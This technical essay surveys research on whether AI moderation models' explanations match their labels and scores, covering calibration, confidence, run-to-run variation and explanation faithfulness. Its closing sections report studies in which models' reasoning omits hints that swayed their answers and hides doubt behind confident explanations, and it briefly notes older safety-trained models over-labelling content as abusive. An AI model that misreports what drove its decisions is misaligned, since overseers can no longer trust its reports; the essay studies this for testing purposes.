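This study didn't test moderation, and newer models have replaced all five models it tested, so its rates don't predict how a moderation system will behave. Its practice of reporting the direction of contradictions is still worth copying. In moderation, GPT-4o's pattern would mean removing posts when the explanation supports keeping them, and Gemini's would mean leaving posts up when the explanation supports removing them. A single contradiction rate would hide the difference between these errors.

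### HateXScore

A hidden-label test treats an explanation as good enough if it points to the right label. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, ask for more. Their metric for hate-speech explanations averages four components, each between 0 and 1:

- **Conclusion:** whether the text states that the post is hateful or non-hateful. The software looks for set phrases.
- **Quotation faithfulness:** whether the text quotes part of the post, and how much the model's probability of "hateful" changes when the software masks the quoted words.
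- **Target group:** whether the text names a protected group from a list that the operator can choose.
- **Consistency:** whether a "hateful" label comes with both an influential quotation and a target group, and a "non-hateful" label with neither.

Hu and Lee applied it to seven models and six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean. Nearly all the explanations of English posts stated a conclusion, but only 47% of LLaMA-8B's explanations of Korean posts did. The overall score often didn't match the accuracy of the labels. Mistral-7B labelled 85% of one English test set correctly but scored only 0.55, while GPT-4o labelled only 56% of another set correctly but scored 0.83.

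Three annotators also judged 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. When the model's label differed from the dataset's, they preferred the model's label in 75% of cases with a HateXScore above 0.5, and the dataset's label in 77% of the other cases. Hu and Lee conclude that a high score can point to errors in the dataset. This is plausible, since in one of their examples the dataset labels an explicit call to hate a racial group as non-hateful. But the annotators read the explanation before deciding, so a convincing explanation may have led some of them to choose the wrong label.

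An explanation that a post mentions a religious group without attacking it would fail the consistency check, although it gives a good reason for the label "non-hateful". The published formulas also don't fit the results. For a "non-hateful" label, quotation faithfulness is high when masking the quoted words changes little, but the consistency check requires it to be below 0.3. In one test, GPT-4o's accuracy and F1 imply that it labelled nearly every post non-hateful. Its quotation faithfulness averaged 0.885, yet it passed the consistency check 99.6% of the time. An operator should therefore read the code before using the metric.

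### Agreement with a wrong label

If a model writes its explanation to suit a label, the two will agree even when the label is wrong. Nghiem and colleagues made training data by telling their models to justify incorrect labels as well as correct ones, so that 100 posts with three possible labels produced 300 explanations. They then trained the models to prefer the explanations of the correct labels. *EVADE* (2025) found something similar outside moderation, in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When researchers asked for explanations of every possible label, language models gave them for all or almost all labels, while people explained an average of only 1.76 labels per item.

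The SMARTER results show that explanations can be consistent with their labels even when many of the labels are wrong. On HateXplain, GPT-4o-mini judged that 97.5% of the Llama model's explanations supported their labels before cross-training. Yet even with 256 training examples per category, Llama reached a macro-F1 of only 0.64. (Macro-F1 is the average across categories of a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.) Many of the explanations must therefore have supported wrong labels. An operator can infer from a high pass rate in the hidden-label test that reviewers will rarely see an explanation that contradicts the decision, but not that the decisions are right or that the stated reasons produced them.

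An explanation as a whole can also support its label even when its individual reasons contribute little. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) treats each explanation as an argument for a position on whether a text is toxic. It reports that plausible justifications did not hold up when the researchers examined how the individual reasons related to each other and to that position.

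### Undecided explanations under firm labels

A count of contradictions misses explanations that support no label. The explanation in the running case comes close to this. If the label "violates" were hidden, some raters would infer "does not violate" from the explanation, and others would answer "cannot tell". A "cannot tell" answer would not count as a contradiction, even though the explanation gives no adequate reason for removing the account.

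Hu and Lee give an example with the opposite label. A post demanded a 75% cut in immigration, and the dataset labelled it hateful. In its explanation, the model wrote that the post "can imply a negative stance towards immigrants", that this could reflect bias, and that the post's implications were difficult to assess without more context. It then concluded firmly that the post was non-hateful. The conclusion component gave the explanation full marks because it contained a conclusion.

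How often an explanation fails to match its label depends partly on what the researchers count. In the SMARTER results, GPT-4o-mini apparently classified no explanation as neutral, perhaps because the models that wrote the explanations had been trained to argue for a label and usually named it. In the code-review study, Gemini produced 313 contradictory or unclear rationales. If its 147 contradictions come from the same outputs, more than half of the 313 were unclear rather than contradictory. On the same assumption, only two of GPT-4o's 63 contradictory or unclear rationales were unclear.

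Some recent definitions of inconsistency cover such cases. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that points to a different answer from "perfunctory" reasoning, which is too thin to have plausibly led to the firm answer that follows. *CORA* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, counts reasoning as inconsistent if it gives no substantive evidence for the answer. Neither paper is about moderation, but both definitions would probably cover the running case.

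An undecided explanation matters more under some labels than others. If the policy is to leave content up unless there is evidence against it, "no clear evidence" is enough to justify "does not violate" but not "violates". The tester should so report undecided explanations separately for each label. Suppose a model labels 900 items "does not violate" and 100 "violates", and the tester finds 5 contradictions and 25 undecided explanations, with 20 of the undecided ones under "violates". The contradiction rate is only 0.5%, but a fifth of the "violates" labels have an undecided explanation, which doesn't support them.

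## Checking the words against the score

An explanation can support its label and still fit the score badly. "This may break the rule" supports the label "violates", but few readers would expect a score of 0.95 beside it. To measure the difference, the tester needs a number for each explanation, called the word value, which can come from a word list, a mapper or a second model.

The word value estimates the likelihood of a violation, so the tester can compare it only with a score that also estimates likelihood, not with one that includes severity. Explanations that a rater marks "cannot tell" have no word value and belong in a separate count, because entering them as 0.5 would treat missing information as a moderate risk.

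### Three measures on six accounts

Rank agreement is the degree to which explanations that sound more certain of a violation come with higher scores. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. The tester replaces each value with its rank, gives tied values the average of their ranks, and computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks.

The average gap is the mean distance between word value and score, ignoring which is higher.

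Threshold disagreement is the share of items whose word value and score fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For these items, someone who acted on the explanation would act differently from the software.

Here are six invented accounts on a platform that removes accounts at 0.6 or higher.

| Account | Word value | Score | Gap | Action by words | Action by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | keep | remove |
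| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | keep | remove |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | keep | remove |
| D | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | remove | remove |
| E | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | remove | remove |
| F | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | remove | remove |

The word values have ranks 1 to 6 and the scores have ranks 2, 2, 2, 4, 5.5 and 5.5, which gives a rank correlation of about 0.93. The average gap between word value and score is 1.4 / 6, or 0.23. But the words and scores lead to different actions for three of the six accounts. There would be a fourth, account D, under the running case's rule of removing accounts only above 0.6.

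The words and scores put items in almost the same order, which is all a review queue needs. But a tester who reported only the rank correlation would miss that the scores are too high for the words at the lower end, which automatic removal depends on.

The average gap can also mislead, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. If every explanation had a word value of 0.55 and every score were 0.65, the average gap would be only 0.10, but the words and the score would lead to different actions on every item. If the word values were 0.95 instead, the gap would be 0.30, but the actions would all be the same. It also helps to report the signed average (score minus word value). In the table the score is never below the word value, so the signed average is also 0.23. A signed average near zero with a large unsigned one would mean that the scores are too high for some explanations and too low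 for others.

Threshold disagreement, like undecided explanations, can be rare overall but common among removals. If 95 of 100 posts are harmless, with words and scores both near zero, and the other five are removed for high scores despite doubtful explanations, the disagreement is 5% of the queue but 100% of the removals.

### Choosing words for a known probability

Words and scores might diverge because models are bad at matching words to numbers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested this in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* by giving models the numbers and asking for the words. The models described simulated forecasts of floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling wins, good restaurants and sightings of the northern lights, so the test did not cover moderation.

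The researchers built 100 Beta distributions by combining ten peak probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.95, with ten levels of concentration, expressed as a hypothetical sample size k between 50 and 950. A larger k gives a narrower distribution. They drew 100 values from each distribution and presented them in a prompt as the output of a forecasting model. The language model then chose one of seven likelihood phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven uncertainty phrases, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers repeated every prompt ten times at each of ten settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

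Consistency is the share of pairs of repetitions in which the model chose the same phrase. What the paper calls calibration is not the agreement with observed frequencies defined earlier. It is closer to rank agreement:

calibration score = (correctly ordered pairs / all pairs) × log(phrases used) / log(7).

Each pair consists of two forecasts that the model gave different phrases. A pair is in the right order if the forecast with the stronger phrase also has the higher peak probability or, for the uncertainty phrases, the larger k. Ties count as half. The second factor penalises a small vocabulary. A model that uses only two phrases can't score above 0.36, even if it orders every pair correctly, and the limits for three and four phrases are 0.56 and 0.71.

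| Model | Likelihood score | Uncertainty score | Consistency, likelihood | Consistency, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
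| Gemma3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

High consistency alone doesn't show that a model's words match the probabilities, because a model that answered "likely" to everything would be perfectly consistent. The DeepSeek model almost always repeated its likelihood phrase, but its phrases barely followed the probabilities.

GPT-5.4 did very well on likelihood. It used one phrase for each peak probability, and its phrases grew steadily stronger as the probability rose. Its choices were also close to the probabilities experts attach to these phrases, with an average error of 0.08. For seven of the other models the error was between 0.24 and 0.41, which is enough to move a phrase across a removal threshold. All nine models overstated the likelihood on average, GPT-5.4 by only 0.01.

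No model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty. All of them relied on a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", whatever the value of k. No model improved when the researchers stated the peak and k in the prompt, so they conclude that the models have difficulty choosing the words rather than reading the numbers.

There are reasons to doubt that the uncertainty scores are as bad as they look. For a Beta distribution with mean μ, the standard deviation is

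SD = √(μ(1 − μ) / (k + 1)).

The widest distribution in the experiment has a peak of 0.45 or 0.55 and a k of 50, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.07. At a peak of 0.45, about 95% of the values lie between 0.32 and 0.59. That is a reasonably firm forecast, so "somewhat certain" is not plainly wrong for it, though "completely uncertain" would be. A model might sensibly describe all 100 distributions with the three phrases that contain the word "certain", and it would then score at most 0.56, even if it assigned those phrases in perfect order. Each prompt appears to have contained a single distribution, so the model could not have known that the widest one was the least certain in the experiment.

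Spread also depends on the peak, not only on k. With k at 50, the standard deviation is 0.07 for a peak of 0.45 but only about 0.035 for a peak of 0.05. When the researchers scored the phrases against the variance instead, GPT-5.4's result rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B's from 0.33 to 0.54, and four models passed 0.40. In some versions of the instructions, the researchers asked how uncertain "the event" is, which may have added to the confusion. An event with a well-established 45% chance is very uncertain, even though the forecast isn't.

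GPT-5.4's result on likelihood is good evidence that a strong model can match words to probabilities when it is given the probabilities. The uncertainty result shows that models use a narrow set of phrases, but 0.37 is a poor measure of the harm this does. A moderation model has a harder job because it must form its own estimate from posts and a policy. If it also relies on a few moderate phrases, the tester can learn little about the strength of the evidence from whether an explanation calls it "somewhat" or "considerably" uncertain.

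### Stated confidence and token probability

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of models' stated confidence with the probabilities they compute. It covers 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. Each model chose an answer and rated its confidence in it from 0 to 10. The researchers divided the rating by 10 and compared it with the token probability of the chosen answer.

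These studies examined confidence stated as a number and did not measure hedges in prose. Their results apply directly to an output such as "confidence: 8", but only by analogy to a phrase such as "the pattern of its posts may suggest it".

Within each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability averaged only 0.135, which means that one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. When both measures were averaged over all the items in each combination, the correlation between the averages was 0.48. A dashboard that plots these averages could therefore look encouraging even though stated confidence would hardly help anyone choose which individual cases to trust.

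Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, had mixed effects. The table compares instruction-tuned models with their base versions.

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with token probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance from token probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The tuned models' ratings were further from their token probabilities and from their actual accuracy, and both differences are statistically significant. Their rank correlation may have been slightly higher, but that difference narrowly misses significance. Moderation systems normally use tuned models, so the tuned models' column is the relevant one.

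Much of the weak correlation coincides with score collapse, in which a model's ratings or token probabilities hardly vary. Smaller base models often gave an 8 or a 10 to nearly everything, and larger tuned models often had token probabilities close to 1. With so little variation, a correlation is hard to detect. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the standard deviation of the 14-billion-parameter base model's ratings fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points, and the correlation across each version's models fell from 0.34 to 0.22. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the drop in variation caused the drop in correlation.

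A low correlation is not always a serious fault. If a model's token probabilities all lie between 0.95 and 0.99 and it writes 9 or 10 every time, the correlation might be near zero, but the average gap would be small and no item would cross a threshold of 0.6. More varied ratings aren't necessarily better. In the researchers' regression, they went with a higher correlation but also with a larger distance from the token probabilities. Before calculating any of the three measures, a tester should plot the scores and the word values to see whether either set has little or no variation. The rank correlation is undefined if all the scores are identical.

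The tone of the prompt changed the ratings but didn't make them more informative. The researchers put a short remark before the task and tested its effect on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Remark before the task | Average rating (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism of earlier answers | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 8.65 | 0.18 |

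Even a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster raised the ratings. Telling the model to report confidence that reflected its own probabilities had no significant effect on either figure. A platform that rewrites its moderation prompt to sound more encouraging may therefore see higher stated confidence, and it should repeat the comparison before drawing conclusions from the rise.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two tasks with free-form answers. They sampled five answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and compared this with the average stated confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the correlations for the tuned Llama and Mistral models ranged from 0.15 to 0.59. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, none exceeded 0.25. Judging alleged harassment often depends on what two people said earlier, so it seems closer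 to CoQA than to TriviaQA.

Token probability is an imperfect measure of a model's uncertainty and an even less reliable guide to whether its answer is correct. On one task, picking the humorous misspelling of a name, the two kinds of confidence were highly correlated even though the answers were often wrong. The models were also small by current standards, so the figure of 0.135 can't be assumed to hold for a large commercial model.

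### Naming an error and over-scoring the answer

Marking exams resembles moderation in that the model applies a written standard and returns both reasons and a number. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models mark 224 answers from real high-school mathematics exams, analysing each answer against the marking scheme before giving a score. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave a score at least two points away from the expert's on 26% of the answers, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 29%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, no score differed from the first expert's by two points or more.

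In two of the published cases, Gemini identified the student's errors but deducted too few points for them. In the first, a student simplifying a trigonometric function wrote 2 sin 2x where the correct term was sin 2x. Gemini labelled this a "Major Error" but gave 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave 2. Gemini had awarded credit for later steps that would have been sound if the function had been right. In the second, a student checked only the first few terms of a sequence before declaring it geometric, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini pointed out both errors but gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

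These cases may not be mismatches between words and score. A converter that picked out "Major Error" would report a mismatch, but a rater who read the whole rationale would see Gemini's explanation of why the later steps earned credit, and would probably predict a high score. On that reading, the words and the number agree with each other, but neither fits the marking scheme. All three measures could look good on a set of such cases.

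A moderation model could make the same kind of error by reporting no clear evidence of coordination and then giving heavy weight to the pattern of posts. To catch this, the rater should use the policy to work out what score the findings listed in the explanation would get. The exam study doesn't show how often this happens, because Mao and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations. They attribute 26 of Gemini's 64 large errors to disagreement about how severely to punish a mistake, but don't report in how many of those Gemini had named the mistake.

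### Variation between runs

A gap between a model's words and its score in a single output may disappear if the model runs again. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, should make repeated runs identical, but on commercial services it often doesn't. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested four models from Google and Anthropic as judges of chatbot answers, giving each model identical material ten times with its version fixed and the temperature at zero.

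Ayyagari's main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts on the same item. If a model calls a post a violation in eight runs out of ten, 16 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 36%. The average flip rate across items on two sets of comparisons ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These averages combine many stable items with a few unstable ones. In a pilot with 50 items, the judge never changed its verdict on 40 of them. On the other ten, 32% of the pairs of runs disagreed, for an overall flip rate of 6.4%. In moderation, the unstable items are likely to be the borderline ones, where a tester would also look for conflicts between words and score.

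Ratings on a scale vary more when the temperature is above zero. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate each chatbot response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent models gave their most frequent rating 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the better and the worse response the same rating in about 42% of pairs on a scale from 1 to 5, and in about 27% on a scale from 1 to 10.

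As one remedy, Girrbach and colleagues tested averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. A model that puts 60% on "7" and 40% on "8" then gets 7.4, with no random draw. This stabilizes the score but not the explanation, which the model still writes one token at a time.

Other studies report very stable model ratings, usually because they look at averages. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of how safely models behave in conversations with images, repeated its safety scoring three times and found very little variation for most of the models it rated. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that the average error in marking physics answers hardly changed with temperature. Such averages can hide many changes in individual ratings. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), running a model judge a second time under the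 same conditions moved its overall result by about one point but changed 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts.

Rank correlation can hide noise in the same way. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) rated 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a response's ratings rose from 0.07 to 1.01, while the correlation between the average rating and the intended level stayed at about 0.88. Averaging removed most of the noise, but a moderation system that acts on a single score doesn't get that benefit.

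### Subtracting the noise

To separate a lasting gap from a chance one, the tester runs each sampled item several times with the live system's prompt and settings, and keeps the explanation and score from every run. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. The table gives invented results for two accounts whose first runs look identical.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
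| First account, score | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| First account, word value | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| First account, score minus words | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Second account, score | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Second account, word value | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Second account, score minus words | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

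The standard error of an average gap is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the square root of the number of runs. With five runs, a 95% range extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the average. For the first account, the range is 0.21 to 0.39, so the score really is higher than the words imply. For the second, it is about −0.15 to 0.27, so the gap of 0.3 in the first run may have been chance. But the second account's score is unstable, falling above the removal threshold in some runs and below it in others.

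For a whole queue, subtracting the noise from the average gap doesn't work, because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel once the sign is gone. Their squares can be separated:

average squared gap in one run = average squared lasting gap + noise variance.

The noise variance is the variance of each item's signed gap across runs, averaged over items. If the root-mean-square gap is 0.25 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, the lasting part of the gap is √(0.0625 − 0.0225) = 0.20.

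Threshold disagreement needs its own baseline. The tester pairs the score from one run with the explanation from another and counts how often they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. From this share the tester subtracts the average of two flip rates, one for the scores and one for the word values:

excess disagreement = disagreement between words and scores − (flip rate of scores + flip rate of words) / 2.

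If words and scores disagree in 20% of pairs, the scores flip in 4% and the word values in 10%, the excess is 13 percentage points (20 minus the average of 4 and 10). It would be zero if, for every item, the words crossed the threshold as often as the score did. The paired outputs should come from different runs, because an explanation and a score from the same run may shift together. The tester should also report the disagreement within runs, since a reviewer sees an explanation and a score from the same run.

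Repeating the runs does not remove errors that occur in every run. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models as essay markers and found that each was consistently wrong in its own direction, and that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The converter that produces the word values can also have a consistent bias. If it assigns 0.2 to "may suggest" but moderators read the phrase as 0.4, every score of 0.5 beside those words will show a lasting gap of 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from the converter. The tester should check the largest lasting gaps against moderators' own readings of the explanations before attributing them to the moderation model.

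## Finding the cause of a mismatch

When a gap between words and score persists across repeated runs, and moderators read the explanation the way the converter did, the operator can start looking for the cause by making controlled changes. The operator takes some items with large gaps and some without, changes one part of the prompt or the evidence, runs each version at least five times, and compares the scores and word values with the original ones. These comparisons are a better guide to the cause than the explanation, which may leave out whatever produced the score.

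Each test also needs a control version with a change that shouldn't matter, such as a neutral sentence of the same length. The experiment on prompt tone showed that even an irrelevant remark can raise a model's stated confidence.

### Words and score answer different questions

In the running example, the model may have scored the harm a coordinated campaign would do, then written about the evidence that one existed. Even smaller differences between questions can change the number a model gives.

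Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, gave 17 models ten facts about people in a US Census survey and had them predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. These facts don't determine the answer, so a good score has to express uncertainty, as in moderation when the posts don't prove coordination. The researchers used two prompts. One asked the model to choose between A and B, and the score came from its token probabilities. The other asked the model to write the probability in digits. The table shows four of the instruction-tuned models.

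| Model | ECE, choice of A or B | ECE, written number | AUROC, choice of A or B | AUROC, written number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Both questions ranked people about equally well for most models, but the values were often very different. Written numbers were better calibrated for every tuned model except Yi 34B, but they can still rank cases poorly. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) reports an average AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.64 when four small open models gave written probabilities about bankruptcies, loans and expiring licences.

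A team can test for this cause by asking the model separately how likely a violation is, how serious it would be if it were real, and how much the available material supports any conclusion. Each question needs a new call so that one answer can't influence the next. If the new likelihoods fit the explanations and the original scores don't, the original scores were measuring something else. The team can check whether that was severity by comparing the scores for a certain but trivial violation, such as a duplicate advert, and a doubtful but grave one, such as a possible threat. A score that measures likelihood should be higher for the advert.

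The census experiment shows that the form of a question changes the number a model gives. This effect is a plausible but unproven cause of mismatches in moderation. It is a more likely cause when a scale mixes confidence with severity, as the one in OpenAI's sample spam policy does.

### The order of score and explanation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 work, distinguishes "predict-then-explain" systems from "explain-then-predict" ones.

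The same work notes that training a model to produce both together can make them more consistent. A language model writes from left to right, so a score that comes before the reasons can't draw on them, even if they mention that the evidence is thin. A score that comes after the reasons can reflect such doubts, but it may not.

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, tested whether severity ratings change when a model gives its reasons before the score. Four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated 25 sets of machine-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), ten times each. The average rating from gpt-4-0613 was 3.26 with the score first and 5.34 with the reasons first, although the reasons were similar. Putting the reasons first also raised the average for gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 from 4.66 to 5.78, but slightly lowered the average for a later model, gpt-4-1106, from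 7.69 to 7.54.

The prompt contained special scoring rules, such as putting the number of issues ahead of their impact. When Chen and colleagues removed these rules in a test on one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the order of the issues and the score made less difference. A model may apply such rules more thoroughly if it lists the issues before scoring. That would matter in moderation, where policies contain many such rules. But the researchers didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so higher scores aren't necessarily better.

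Studies that did measure accuracy have conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (Jia, Komma and colleagues, 2024) found that models labelled dialogues more accurately if they analysed them first. But in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model's ratings agreed better with human annotations when the score came first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that dropping the explanation generally hurt model judges on easy items but had mixed effects on hard ones, where a few of the strongest models improved slightly. The only one of these studies on moderation, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024), found that models detected hate speech better with short, direct prompts than with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

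An operator should therefore test both orders before adopting one. If the score moves towards the words when the reasons come first, the model probably gave its original score too early. If the score stays the same and the wording changes, the score was probably shaping the explanation. Models that reason at length before answering need a different test, because swapping two fields in the final answer leaves the earlier reasoning in place. The operator can give such a model its own explanation in two separate calls, one with the explanation as written and one with the doubts replaced by firm claims, and ask for a score each time. If the scores are the same, the doubts have no effect on the score.

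A score can also come from outside the model, for instance when the prompt includes a cheaper classifier's rating of the post. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test that shows a judge a random score presented as a genuine earlier one. The prompt containing this score also adds an attempt number, so the test can't isolate the score's effect. An operator can do so by keeping every field the same and changing only the score.

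Order effects are demonstrated for dialogue ratings by older models. In moderation they are plausible and cheap to check.

### No "inconclusive" option

If the only permitted labels are "violates" and "does not violate", a model with too little evidence can express this only in the explanation. A score computed from token probabilities can hide the lack of evidence. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.07 to "violates", 0.03 to "does not violate" and 0.90 to other words, such as "unclear". Software that compares only the two permitted labels reports 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.03) = 0.7, the score in the running case. Operators with access to token probabilities should check how much of the total probability the permitted labels receive.

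To test forced choices when evidence is scarce, Cruz and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B only a person's place of birth and race, then added two facts at a time. Both versions were less confident with fewer facts, as they should be. But the standard deviation of the tuned model's scores was between 0.16 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base model. Tuned models tended to give scores near 0 or 1 even when the facts could not justify them, while base models stayed too close to 0.5. The tuned models' overconfidence shrank considerably when the researchers asked for a written number instead, which suggests the forced choice was part of the cause.

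Adding a third option may not be enough. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open models on comparing pairs of summaries, most of them paraphrases with the same content. All the prompts allowed the verdict "Tie", but models that gave a verdict and then a brief explanation almost never used it. When the prompt listed criteria such as accuracy and completeness, the models declared 71–84% of equivalent pairs a tie. This rose to 82–94% when they first had to write notes with quotations and then score from those notes alone.

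These figures don't show how often the models missed real differences, since a judge that answered "Tie" every time would score 100%. An operator who adds an "inconclusive" label should therefore include clear violations and clearly innocent posts in the test. If only the items with doubtful explanations move to the new label, the old format was probably causing the mismatch. If nothing moves, the operator should repeat the test, asking for evidence notes before the verdict. Studies have demonstrated the effect of the answer format for income predictions and summaries, but not for moderation.

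### A preference for caution

A model may raise a score because missing a real campaign seems worse than flagging an innocent account, or lower one to avoid a wrongful removal. There is little direct evidence that this causes mismatches between scores and explanations. It is plausible because some older safety-trained models labelled too much content as abusive, but that finding concerns labels, not scores.

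A likelihood shouldn't depend on what the platform does with it, so we can test whether a score is only a likelihood by keeping the evidence fixed and varying the stated consequences. One version of the prompt states that a high score removes the account permanently, another that it sends the case to a reviewer, and a third that missed campaigns have put people in danger. If the third version raises the score from 0.5 to 0.7 while the explanation stays the same, and a neutral sentence in its place does not, the score includes a judgement about how harmful it would be to miss a campaign.

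This test keeps the account, the posts and the alleged violation the same in every version, whereas the test for severity compares different violations.

### Habitual hedging

A model may write "may suggest" because cautious phrasing is its usual style. The earlier finding that GPT-5's hedges did not predict whether its answers were right makes this plausible in moderation, but nobody has shown it there.

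The operator can look for the cause of a mismatch by varying the strength of the evidence. For the removed account, one version might contain only its posts, a second might add five accounts that posted the same words within a minute, and a third might add a group chat in which the owner agrees on a target and a time. A fourth might remove every post about the target. If the score rises with the evidence but "may suggest" appears in all four explanations, the model hedges regardless of the evidence. If the wording changes but the score stays at 0.7, the score isn't responding to the evidence, possibly because of score collapse. If neither changes, the operator has no reason to trust either.

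### Hints and changed inputs

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the answer. An operator can test this by inserting a hint that shouldn't matter, such as "a senior moderator thinks this violates the policy". If the hint changes the label or score more than ordinary variation would, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Items on which the hint has no effect don't test faithfulness, because there is no influence to report.

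Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, used this design on eight open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They added hints to multiple-choice mathematics problems, including a user's suggested answer, a claim about what most people chose, and solved examples that all had the same letter as the answer. Their measure subtracts ordinary variation:

hint effect = (disagreement with hint − ordinary disagreement) / (1 − ordinary disagreement).

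If two runs without the hint disagree 10% of the time, and a run with the hint disagrees with one without it 37% of the time, the effect is (0.37 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.30. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the effect was 0.48 for the smallest DeepSeek model and 0.18 for the largest, and 0.45 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.13 for the largest. Random variation probably inflates these figures a little, because negative values for single questions were counted as zero.

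Yang and colleagues then compared the reasoning with the final output in cases where the answer had changed. For the two smallest models, the final output could contradict the answer in the reasoning in more than 30% of these cases. In all eight models, the reasoning sometimes included expressions of doubt or guesswork that were missing from the confident explanation that followed. A moderation team that sees only a short rationale could miss such doubts.

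When the prompt set a limit on length, the share of Qwen3-8B's output spent on reasoning fell from 78% to 33%, and that reasoning more often left out what had influenced the model. A platform that limits reasoning to save money should repeat its faithfulness tests afterwards. The exact rates are unlikely to hold for today's much larger models, but size alone doesn't solve the problem. Tapwal and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which found that the reasoning of leading models at the time often left out hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

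An explanation can also change when the verdict doesn't. Tapwal and colleagues attached false or meaningless labels to the summaries. When the verdict stayed the same, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards the label, compared with 25–35% of Llama-3.1-8B's and at most about 10% of the other three models'. They also report that the explanations changed by an average of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the published formula, this would mean that the two explanations had nearly opposite meanings, which is hard to believe when they support the same verdict, so the figure is best ignored.

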